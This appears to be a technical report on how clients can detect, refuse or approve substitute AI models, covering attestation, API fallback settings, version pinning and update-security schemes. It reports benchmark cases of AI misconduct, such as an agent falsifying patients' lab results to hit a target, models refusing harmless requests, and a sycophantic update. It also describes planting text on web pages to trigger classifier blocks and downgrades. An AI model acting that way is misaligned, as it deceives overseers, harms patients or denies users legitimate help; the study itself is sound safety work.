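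Spot checks would take much less computation than proving every answer. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its model in advance and sends a small commitment to the model's internal results with each answer. The customer decides afterwards which answers to audit, so the provider can't run the correct model only for those. The records needed for an audit take up about 1 KB per token, and the provider can delete them if nobody asks for an audit in time.

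If each audit conclusively identified the model, one substituted answer in the sample would expose the service, whereas the statistical tests need more than one. Very rare substitution would still take thousands of audits to catch.

### What a signed test result covers

Attestation can show that a model scored *R* on a test, but it doesn't ensure that the test is good. In Bicakci's words, it "does not certify that the model made a good decision". In *Attestable Audits*, the model in the enclave gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 ToxicChat prompts, or 2.4%. With a sample this small, the true rate on similar prompts could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%. Only 1.78% of ToxicChat's messages are jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's refusals, so 500 prompts would include about nine. A customer worried about jailbreaks would learn far more from a test of 50,000 such attempts, but the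 signature would be equally valid for either test.

A developer can also choose which results to publish. If it ran ten audits of this model, each with a different sample of 500 prompts, the best would typically show about seven toxic answers, or 1.4%, and all ten statements would be genuine. Imamura therefore advises clients to specify the exact audit they require instead of accepting whichever certificate the developer presents. Requiring every audit to go into the public log would also help, if the developer couldn't run private ones first.

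The signed statement should also record how the auditor ran the model. The ToxicChat test used a particular temperature and an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and a company that adds its own system prompt may get different results from the same weights. Kaplan's tests showed that the reasoning setting can matter just as much, but an attestation covering only the weights would show the same digest with reasoning on or off.

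## Refusing a substitute: settings, clients and costs

Clients can refuse some substitutes without special hardware or cryptographic proofs. Several AI services already report when a different model has answered, and some let the customer forbid such substitutions. Because these reports are the service's own statements, a client that relies on them can detect only the substitutions that the service honestly reports.

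### How Anthropic's API handles a blocked request

When a safety classifier blocks a request sent to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the API tries another model only if the calling program has asked for a fallback. Otherwise, it returns a reply whose `stop_reason` is `refusal`, usually with a category such as `cyber` or `bio`.

The API therefore fails closed by default, but it returns the refusal with HTTP status 200, the code for success. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will never detect these refusals.

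A developer who would rather have an answer adds a `fallbacks` parameter to the request, with one of two values:

- **A list of up to three models**, which the API tries in order. Each must be a permitted substitute for the requested model. For Fable 5, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* gives these as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.
- **The word `default`**, which leaves the choice to Anthropic. The API picks a model according to the category of the refusal, and Anthropic can change its choices without any change to the developer's program.

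The list lets a developer pin the substitute as well as the original, and allow only models they have tested. With `default`, the developer approves a fallback without knowing which model it will be.

In both cases, only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the feature returns an error to the program instead of switching models.

### How a reply shows which model wrote it

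A reply from Anthropic's API can show a fallback in three places:

- The `model` field names the model that produced the reply.
- A `fallback` marker in the content shows where one model took over from another.
- The usage record, `usage.iterations`, lists each attempt for billing. An attempt by a substitute has the type `fallback_message`.

A program can't detect every substituted answer from the marker alone. For about an hour after a fallback, the API keeps a record of which model answered and can send later turns of the conversation directly to that model. Those turns have no marker because no model declined them. If Opus 4.8 wrote ten answers in a row this way, a program that counted markers would report one fallback.

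*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described another gap when the model launched on 9 June. It affected streaming, in which the API sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If a classifier blocked the request before any output, the stream began with the substitute's answer and did not indicate the switch.

This part of the guide is out of date. Anthropic's current documentation, like an earlier version, describes a marker at the start of such streams. Turns sent directly to the substitute still have no marker, and they are now more common because Anthropic has extended direct routing from ordinary requests to streams.

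A program that reads only the stream's opening event will record the wrong model if a classifier interrupts Fable 5 halfway through an answer, because that event has already named Fable 5. The usage record, which Bricken and colleagues recommended, is still the reliable check. The program should also read `stop_reason`, because the record contains a `fallback_message` entry even when the last substitute has refused.

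### Settings elsewhere

Anthropic's own apps have the opposite default. They switch models automatically, show a notice and label the answer. The conversation then stays on the substitute until the user changes it back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes riskier biology questions to Opus 5, while Opus 5 doesn't pass any biology questions to another model. Both models block attempts to extract their hidden reasoning, and neither offers a substitute in those cases.

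OpenAI's API returns an error with the code `cyber_policy` when its safeguards block cybersecurity requests, sometimes partway through a stream. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that repeated suspicious activity can lead to a temporary suspension. If a company gives each user an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation, including people who did nothing suspicious.

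Gateways and cloud platforms have their own settings, some with confusing names. In OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, `allow_fallbacks` controls whether a backup company may serve the same model, not whether a different model may answer. A strict customer would still turn it off, because another company may run the model at lower precision. OpenRouter also lets customers list the companies and precisions they will accept.

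By default, OpenRouter can switch to a different model after any error if the caller has listed alternatives. It accepts a `fallbacks` parameter in the same format as Anthropic's, but according to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, downtime and rate limits trigger it as well as refusals. A developer who moved a program from Anthropic's API to OpenRouter without changing that parameter would start getting substitutes during outages.

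On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a customer can choose an exact version of an OpenAI model. But Microsoft's *Working with models* explains that if the customer leaves the upgrade option unset, Azure switches to the current default version when the chosen one retires. To prevent this, the customer must select `NoAutoUpgrade`, and the service returns errors once the chosen version retires.

| Service | What happens by default | How to refuse a substitute |
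|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | A blocked request returns a refusal | Leave out `fallbacks` |
| Claude apps | A blocked request may go to another model, with a notice | Turn off automatic switching |
| OpenRouter, other companies | A backup company may serve the same model | Set `allow_fallbacks` to false |
| OpenRouter, other models | No switch unless the caller lists alternatives | List only one model |
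| Azure | The version changes when the old one retires | Select `NoAutoUpgrade` |

Some companies run a gateway such as LiteLLM, where an administrator can set fallbacks for a model centrally. A program could then get an answer from a substitute model even if its developer listed none.

### A client rule that fails closed

A program that will accept only Fable 5 could apply this rule to each reply from Anthropic's API:

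1. If `stop_reason` is `refusal`, stop with an error.
2. If `model` is missing or is anything other than `claude-fable-5`, stop.
3. If `usage.iterations` contains a `fallback_message` entry, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the answer.

Step 3 usually repeats step 2, but it also catches a stream that changed models halfway. But the user may have read the substitute's text before the usage record arrives. A streaming program should therefore check the model name in the opening event and stop at the first `fallback` marker.

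Here is the rule applied to three replies. In the third, a dishonest relay has sent the request to a cheaper model and filled in the fields itself.

| | Normal reply | Labelled fallback | Mislabelled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | A cheaper model |
| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | `end_turn` | `end_turn` |
| `model` | `claude-fable-5` | `claude-opus-4-8` | `claude-fable-5` |
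| `fallback_message` entry | None | `claude-opus-4-8` | None |
| Result | Accept | Stop at step 2 | Accept |

The third reply passes, despite coming from an undisclosed substitute, because every field the rule checks is identical to the normal reply's. The rule therefore blocks only the provider that disclosed its fallback. More checks on the same fields wouldn't help without something the relay can't forge, such as an attested digest of the model.

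Anthropic alleges that something similar happened on a large scale. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, of sending their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as their own. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic wirft chinesischen Rivalen Schummelei vor* (2026) reports the same accusation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

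If the accusation is true, a customer's client software would have read the expected model name and accepted the answer. The harm Anthropic describes is that sensitive military and government data reached a company the customers hadn't chosen, though Claude may well have been the better model.

### The missing independent client

On the web, the browser that refuses a connection usually comes from a different company than the website. Google is one exception, since it makes Chrome and also runs some of the most visited sites. But someone who doesn't trust how Chrome treats Google's sites can open them in Firefox, which also enforces HSTS.

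Most people use an AI model through its provider's app. In the Claude apps, Anthropic builds the classifier that blocks a request, chooses the substitute, writes the notice and decides whether the user can turn off switching. Its current choices are fairly good, but no outside software enforces them.

In February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had selected GPT-5.3-Codex and noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that detailed logging showed `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the `model` field of a reply. OpenAI's server had sent the substitute's name, but the app hadn't displayed it.

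Four days after that log entry, Matin (2026) added the missing check to Codex in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*. The app now compares the model the server reports with the one the user requested, and shows one warning per turn if they differ. An independent client could have made this comparison from the start, and stopped instead of warning.

Specialists do have independent clients. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, records which model wrote each answer and shows the number of fallbacks in its results. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* also describes an option, `fail_on_refusal`, that turns a refusal into an error. Without it, a refused test question typically scores zero and looks the same as a wrong answer.

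Inspect's documentation also shows how hard it is for an outsider to keep such a client up to date. It lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Fable 5, although Anthropic also permits Opus 5. A client with that list built in would wrongly reject Opus 5. A better client would read the current list from Anthropic's API, but then Anthropic would decide what the client accepts.

Turbot's *Azure > AI Foundry > Deployment > Model Version* describes an outside tool that compares the version in use with a required one and, if they differ, raises an alarm or restores the required version. Turbot advises customers to select `NoAutoUpgrade` as well, because otherwise Azure's upgrades and the tool's corrections will "fight each other". Like Inspect, the tool is for technical staff, and someone chatting with a model on a phone has nothing comparable.

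### What refusing costs

In June 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56% without them. A client that refused the substitute would have lost correct answers to more than a third of these questions.

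Yet the score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Most of the loss was in subjects the classifiers covered, so a programmer might hardly notice it, while a biologist would find the model almost useless. Anthropic has since loosened the biology classifier, so the loss on science questions is probably smaller now.

Refusals disrupt agents more because agents take many steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of triggering a classifier, only about 37% of 100-step tasks would finish uninterrupted (0.99^100). On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, compared with 22.8% on those Fable 5 handled alone. A client that stopped when blocked would have passed none of the interrupted tasks.

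Stopping can also leave work half done. An agent might have changed four of ten files when the refusal arrives, and the other six may no longer work with them. If several agents share a job, only the one that received the refusal falls back, so a strict client has to decide whether to stop that agent or all of them. In Inspect, with `fail_on_refusal` on, the first refusal ends the entire test run unless the tester has changed another setting.

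An outsider might be able to cause these interruptions deliberately. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Someone could put text about building malware on a page that an agent is likely to visit. If the client allows fallbacks, planting that text is a downgrade attack that works despite encryption. A client that fails closed prevents the downgrade, but the attacker can still stop the agent's work.

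Refusing a substitute may deprive someone of a safer answer. Suppose a person in distress is talking to GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's safety router passes a message to GPT-5. If the app accepted only GPT-4o, the person would get an error message instead of GPT-5's reply.

A client could make an exception for switches made for safety reasons. Anthropic's `fallback` marker includes the category of the refusal that caused the switch, so the client could accept an Opus model after a `bio` refusal and reject it otherwise. But turns sent directly to the substitute have no marker, so the client would have to remember the reason from earlier in the conversation. A dishonest relay could invent a safety reason for every substitution.

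### Refusing, warning or asking first

A warning avoids most of these problems because the user still gets an answer. It works only if someone sees it, understands it and can act on it. In the June tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each model switch in a log entry separate from the answer. Anthropic had disclosed the fallbacks, but the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

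Frequent warnings also lose their effect. Chrome's developers waited until few pages used plain HTTP before warning everyone about it. Fable 5's warnings are rare for most people, but Anthropic tells those who use it for cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates. Someone who sees the warning many times a day will probably stop reading it.

OpenAI's Codex can ask the user before switching models. When some GPT-5.6 models need extra time for a safety check, Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. The user can wait or accept, and OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". Similarly, if the user turns off automatic switching in the Claude apps, the conversation pauses instead of switching models, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model.

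When a person is reading the answers, asking them before switching models is better than refusing outright or warning them afterwards, because they know what they need the answer for and can judge whether a less capable model is good enough. A person in distress is an exception. A question about model versions would be an unwelcome interruption, so it would be kinder to switch and label the change clearly.

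Asking the user to approve a substitute model doesn't work when nobody is there to reply. If a hospital's program files a model's answers directly into patient records, a warning might go unread until after a doctor has acted on the record. That program should accept only models the hospital has tested, and pass the case to a staff member when none of them is available.

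## When locking in a version makes users less safe

If researchers find a flaw in a model a month after it passes a hospital's tests, a program that accepts only the approved version will keep requiring the flawed one. HSTS avoids this problem because plain HTTP never becomes safer than HTTPS. If each new version of a model were at least as safe as the one before it, an equally simple rule could work for models, and the program would accept its approved version or anything newer.

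### Whether newer models are safer

Newer models tend to be safer. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Models released later tended to violate medical ethics less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. A correlation of −1 would mean that the newer of any two models was the safer.

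A correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate leaves many exceptions. As a rough guide, if the two followed a joint normal distribution, the newer of two randomly chosen models would be safer about 72% of the time, or about 64% among proprietary models, where the correlation was −0.40. The trend was also uneven within the Gemini and Qwen families. It is stronger evidence that today's models are safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a violation rate of 93.3%, than that a given release is safer than the one before it.

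Some direct comparisons of successive models strongly favour the newer one. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran coding agents four times on each combination of a task and the software around the model. Opus 4.6 behaved unsafely at least once on 227 combinations where Opus 4.8 never did, while the reverse happened on only seven.

Other comparisons found clear reversals. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the other 25 patients' lab results so that they passed the screening.

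Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate of misconduct fell in five of the successors and rose in four. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% of runs in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. Sampling noise could easily explain the other seven changes in rate, so the five improvements are less certain than these two large regressions. However, the average severity of misconduct fell clearly in three of the five models that improved.

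The scenarios are artificial, and other AI models judged the results, so the percentages don't predict how often these agents would misbehave in real use. The comparison between versions is more reliable because both versions of each model faced the same scenarios and judges.

Safety can also get worse and then recover. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search for prompts that drew harmful answers from four generations of Google's open Gemma models.

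| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |

Mitra ran three searches per model, and Gemma 3 did worst in each. That is too few to establish statistical significance, and the models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion weights. Still, a customer who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because it was newer probably made their service easier to misuse.

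Comparing only the oldest and newest versions can miss a temporary decline. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often models' code worked and how often it was also secure. With 50 samples per task, the gap for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models widened in the middle versions before narrowing. Even a small update may reverse an improvement. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better than its fallback model, Opus 4.8, but that the later point release, Fable 5.1, was weaker than both.

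Records of real use are harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 14,420 health conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. In all four countries, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. In India, it rose from 10.9% to 28.9%. But the newer models served later conversations, when people may have been asking about more serious problems.

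### Two versions that are each a downgrade

An average can also hide opposite changes in two safety properties. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models and their successors with the same 726 prompts, all written to draw out harmful answers. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. The results for OpenAI's models were:

| Attack success rate | Text only | Text with an image |
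|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |

GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o in an app that accepts only text, but GPT-4o is safer in an app where users upload pictures, and by a much larger margin. A client configured to refuse "anything weaker than GPT-4o" would therefore have to accept GPT-5 in the first app and reject it in the second. ChatGPT's safety router moves some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which could be the right choice for those conversations and still make harmful images more of a problem.

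The four-point difference on text may not be real, because it is small and a different group rated each generation. The 18-point difference on images is much harder to dismiss. Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 show a similar reversal. Gemma 4 did far better than Gemma 2 on cybercrime and far worse on misinformation, although the results for both topics varied a lot between searches.

A model can also refuse more harmless requests as it becomes stricter. Nakao and Takemoto gave each model a harmless version of every harmful instruction. Within the Claude and Gemini families, models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions. In a hospital, a robot that ignores a reasonable request may also put a patient at risk.

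The more safety properties a customer considers, the less likely it is that one version is at least as good as the other on all of them. Suppose each property is equally likely to favour either version, independently of the others. The chance that one version wins on all *k* properties is then 2 × (1/2)^*k*, which is 50% for two properties, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Real safety properties are partly related, so one version wins on all of them more often than this, but versions still soon become hard to rank from least to most safe as the number of properties grows.

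"Weaker" therefore has to be defined by a specific property. A client could enforce a rule such as "the model answers no more than 10% of the harmful image prompts in this test, in this serving configuration". The rule has to include the configuration because safeguards outside the model may be what makes the service safe. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because moderation in the API blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model.

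### An exact pin and a minimum version

Suppose a hospital has approved version 2 of a model, and researchers then find a way to make it reveal patient records. The developer fixes the flaw in version 3.

If the hospital's program is pinned to exactly version 2, it keeps using the flawed model even after a repair is available, until someone changes the pin. A client that had pinned Fable 5's whole serving configuration in June 2026 would have had the same problem in July, because it would have rejected Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier.

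A minimum-version rule, which accepts version 2 or anything later, lets the hospital use version 3 immediately. But it still accepts version 2 until someone raises the minimum, so a platform that has not upgraded can keep serving the flawed model. The rule also accepts later versions that nobody at the hospital has tested. A customer who set Grok 4.1 as the minimum would have accepted Grok 4.20 despite its higher rate of misconduct, while an exact pin would have rejected it.

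Sometimes the fix for a bad update is to restore an older version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. A client that refused any version older than the newest it had seen would have rejected the restored model.

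Uptane's *Deployment Best Practices v.2.0.0*, guidance for securing car software updates, describes a release counter attached to each piece of software. The car refuses software with a lower counter than the installed version's. The guidance advises manufacturers to raise the counter only when cars must not go back to older software, for instance because it has a known security flaw. If an update turns out to be unreliable, the manufacturer can return to the previous version as long as both have the same counter.

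An AI provider could number its models in the same way, so that the minimum reflected a decision about safety instead of a release date. But it would have to make one decision for all its customers. If it barred GPT-4o because GPT-5 did better on text, it would harm those who cared about images.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

A client also needs to learn when the approved version changes, and an attacker may try to prevent this. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for protecting software updates, addresses two such attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers files older than those the client has already seen, so that the client installs a version with known flaws. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same files, so that the client never learns about newer ones. As with signed model files, a valid signature alone prevents neither attack.

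TUF's defence is to give each signed list of approved files a version number and an expiry date. Leaving out some intermediate files, a client does the following:

1. It starts with trusted keys that arrived with the software.
2. It downloads the latest list and checks the signature.
3. It compares the list's number with the last one it accepted. If the new number is lower, it rejects the list as a possible rollback.
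4. It checks the expiry date. If the list has expired, it stops and reports a possible freeze.
5. It downloads the file and compares its hash with the one on the list.

Suppose the hospital receives lists of approved models through a cloud platform that would rather not upgrade. List 12 approves version 2 of the model and expires on 8 March. On 3 March the approver learns of the flaw and publishes list 13, which approves only version 3. If the platform sends list 11, the hospital's program rejects it because 11 is lower than 12. If the platform sends list 12 again, the program keeps using version 2 until the list expires on 8 March. The expiry date limits the delay to five days, whereas without one the platform could have continued indefinitely.

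TUF can't force the platform to deliver list 13, because anyone who controls the connection can block it. TUF can only ensure that the client eventually notices.

The numbers order the lists, not the models, so if version 3 turns out to be worse, list 14 can approve version 1 again. The client will accept list 14 because 14 is higher than 13, but it will still reject an old list offered by an attacker. This is a great advantage for AI models because the client never needs to determine which version is safer in general.

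Frequent renewal requires a signing key on a computer connected to the internet, where someone might steal it. TUF therefore uses that key only to confirm that a list is current, and recommends keeping the keys that approve files offline. A thief with the online key could prolong a freeze until the other signed files expired, but couldn't approve a different model.

A thief with more of the keys could publish a list with an enormous version number, so that clients would reject every later genuine list as a rollback. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a fast-forward attack. Hostile key pins could cause a similar lockout, but TUF provides a way to recover. The publisher uses its root keys to replace the stolen ones, and clients then delete the version numbers they had stored.

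For a remote model, which the client can't hash itself, step 5 would need an attested digest.

### Approvals that expire

An approval that expires follows TUF's principle that trust should end unless someone renews it. The client accepts only the versions on a current list and accepts none once the list expires.

| Situation | Exact pin | Minimum version | Expiring approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a flaw in the approved version | Keeps the flawed version and refuses the fix until the customer moves the pin | Accepts the fix, but also the flawed version until someone raises the minimum | Drops the flawed version when a new list arrives, or at expiry if an attacker blocks the list |
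| The newest version is less safe | Refuses it | Accepts it | Refuses it unless the approver lists it |
| An older version is the repair | Refuses it until the customer moves the pin | Refuses it if it is below the minimum | Accepts it once the approver lists it |
| Nobody maintains the rule | Works until the provider retires the version | Works, but may accept untested versions | Stops at expiry |

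A browser becomes less strict when its HSTS rule expires, but this client accepts no model at all once its list expires. An approver who forgets to renew a list therefore shuts down every client that relies on it.

If an approver approves a list for seven days and renews it every day, its server can fail for about six days without interrupting anyone. But an attacker who freezes the list just after someone finds a flaw can also keep users on the flawed version for six or seven days. A one-day approval would nearly eliminate this risk, but a weekend failure at the approver would then cause an outage at the hospital.

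The hospital can reduce the risk of having no usable model by keeping two tested versions on the list, much as key pinning required a backup key. It could also approve a version only for certain uses. Then, if someone finds a flaw in how version 2 handles images, a program that sends only text may not need to stop using it.

Of the three rules, expiring approvals work best for a service where safety matters and someone is paid to maintain the list. An exact pin is better for a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment on the same model, flaws included. A minimum version suits the software that runs a model, where a security patch usually does make the new version safer.

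### Testing a successor before moving the pin

Whichever rule a customer uses, someone eventually has to judge a new version, if only because the provider is retiring the old one. They can do this with a regression test, which reruns earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has broken.

A change in the average score between versions can hide questions on which performance moved the other way. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on difficult mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems got reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average fell by 4.1 points, although 9% of the problems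 got reliably better.

These questions measured ability, not safety, but an average refusal rate could hide the same mixture of better and worse answers. There is also no easy way to predict which answers will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the most useful warning sign varied by task. For example, the new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions but not for code.

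A model change that a person might not notice could break a program that expects an exact format. Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions when Xu and Wu marked strictly, but only 0.04 points lower when they ignored small differences in format.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a procedure that keeps different risks separate. With an addition from *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which recommends a fixed set of cases, it works roughly like this:

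1. The customer writes down what the model must do for each type of risk. For a coding assistant, this might mean that database code passes more than 95% of its tests, structured output is always valid and generated code has no security violations.
2. The customer collects test cases for each requirement, including past failures.
3. The current and new versions answer every case several times, with the same prompts and settings.
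4. The customer moves the pin only if the new version meets every requirement. A gain in one category can't make up for a failure in another.
5. The customer repeats the tests whenever the model, the provider or the prompts change.

Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts on several Claude models. Results for tasks that needed structured output varied a lot between versions, while database and login code stayed mostly stable. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the service, but they had run each prompt only three to five times, so the difference may be due to chance.

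They also acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A small test can't establish that a model meets a requirement of "no violations". Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in the 40 scenarios that Li and colleagues used, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8% in similar scenarios. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 370 scenarios without a failure.

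Repeating the questions costs more. Xu and Wu needed 45,000 requests for each model. But they cite earlier work in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose answers hadn't. A small customer could save money by repeating only the questions where a mistake would do serious harm.

If someone has just found a dangerous flaw in the old version, the hospital may not have time to run the full set of tests on the new one. It could first test whether the new version fixes the flaw and meets the hospital's most important patient safety requirements. It could then approve it for a week and finish the remaining tests before the approval expires.

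## A preload list for models, worked through

The hospital in these examples has staff who can test a model and renew its approval every week. A small clinic probably doesn't, so it has to rely on someone else's tests. Someone could publish a shared list of models and the tests they had passed. The clinic's software would include the list and check it before using a service, much as a browser does with its list of HTTPS sites. Nobody runs such a list for AI models, so the one described here is hypothetical, though researchers have proposed or built most of its parts separately.

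### Earlier proposals

Schnabl and colleagues came closest with their attestable audits, but their design has no list stored on the client before it connects, no expiry date for approvals and no rule about fallback models. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a log of "golden values", the known-good digests of a developer's model files and of the components that serve them.

Other projects try to make model cards trustworthy. Model cards are documents in which developers describe a model's uses, limits and test results. *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that people write them by hand, so without signatures or outside checks they remain "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence". Its software produces a signed inventory of a model's components during training. *TAIBOM* (2025) also uses signed records, and adds checks of the code, weights and configuration while the system runs. Google (2025)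 announced an industry working group on tamper-proof model cards. Work on signing model files has progressed further, and NVIDIA already marks signed files with a badge in its catalogue.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for an internet standard that expired in October 2026, describes much of what a client would do. The service signs each answer together with the model's name, a digest of its weights and a hash of the question. The client checks the signature and can then compare the digest with "known-good model versions". Sharif makes that comparison optional and doesn't specify who decides which versions are good, but a shared list would settle that.

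Today's services are far from supporting this. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned model names and seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets outsiders confirm that the model being served is the one tested. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while customers request names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic came closest, because its system card for Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

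The hosting company Replicate shows that a better link is practical. It identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents, and customers can request an old version by its hash. They still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash.

### A sample entry

Suppose an auditor has tested version 2 of a medical model on the hospital's cloud platform. The entry might look like this, with invented names and shortened codes:

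| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Service | `api.cloudplatform.example` |
| Model name | `medmodel-2` |
| Accepted measurement | Serving program `3f9a…`, full configuration `b71c…` |
| Named property | Gives in to at most 3% of attempts to extract another patient's records |
| Test | Records test 4, digest `e05d…`, 2,000 attempts, reasoning on |
| Result | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) |
| Auditor's signature | Example Audits, `9c42…` |
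| Approved | 1 March 2027 |
| Expires | 8 March 2027 |
| Allowed fallback | `medmodel-1`, only after a safety classifier declines a request |

The entry names the service because the same model can behave differently on different platforms. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default in ways that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Platforms can also retire a model on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's platform listed it until 10 September.

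The measurement covers the weights and the whole serving configuration. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) similarly argues for documenting entire systems instead of models alone.

A program can act on the named property only if everyone uses the same terms for it, and currently they don't. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. The list's keeper would have to define a small set of properties and tests, and reject entries that used anything else.

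The auditor has to allow for chance when comparing the result with the 3% limit. With 38 failures in 2,000 attempts, the true rate on similar attempts is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%, which is below the limit. A model that failed 55 times would also have a measured rate under 3%, but its true rate could be as high as 3.6%, so a careful auditor wouldn't sign.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) objects to trusting a model because of its hash, since "the identity of a model does not alone establish the trustworthiness" of it. The test result addresses this objection for only one property. The survey also notes that even someone with the weights has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training. A sabotaged model could therefore have an entirely accurate entry.

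Storage isn't a serious obstacle. An entry like this takes up roughly a kilobyte, so a thousand would need about as much space as the web's preload list did in early 2023.

### From request to answer

The hospital's program would use the list as follows:

1. It arrives with the keeper's public keys and a copy of the list, by a route that the cloud platform doesn't control.
2. Every day it fetches the latest list. It rejects a list that has an invalid signature, a lower number than the last one or an expiry date in the past.
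3. Before it sends a question, it looks up the service and the model name. If it finds no current entry, it stops.
4. It sends the platform a fresh random value and checks the signed statement that comes back. If the measurement differs from the entry's, it stops.
5. It sends the question over a connection that only the attested program can read.
6. It checks which model answered. If it was the requested one, the program accepts the answer.
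7. If another model answered, the program accepts it only if the entry allows that model for the reason given, and the substitute has a current entry and a matching measurement of its own.
8. After a refusal, it tells the staff which check failed and sends the keeper a report without the question's text.

The reports in step 8 serve a purpose similar to that of Certificate Transparency. If fifty hospitals report the same mismatch within an hour, the keeper can warn everyone else.

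Most services can't supply the statement in step 4. A client could skip that step and rely on the model name in the reply, perhaps with statistical tests running in the background. A security scoring scheme in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) gives two points out of three for pinning a version without verifying it, and three for doing both.

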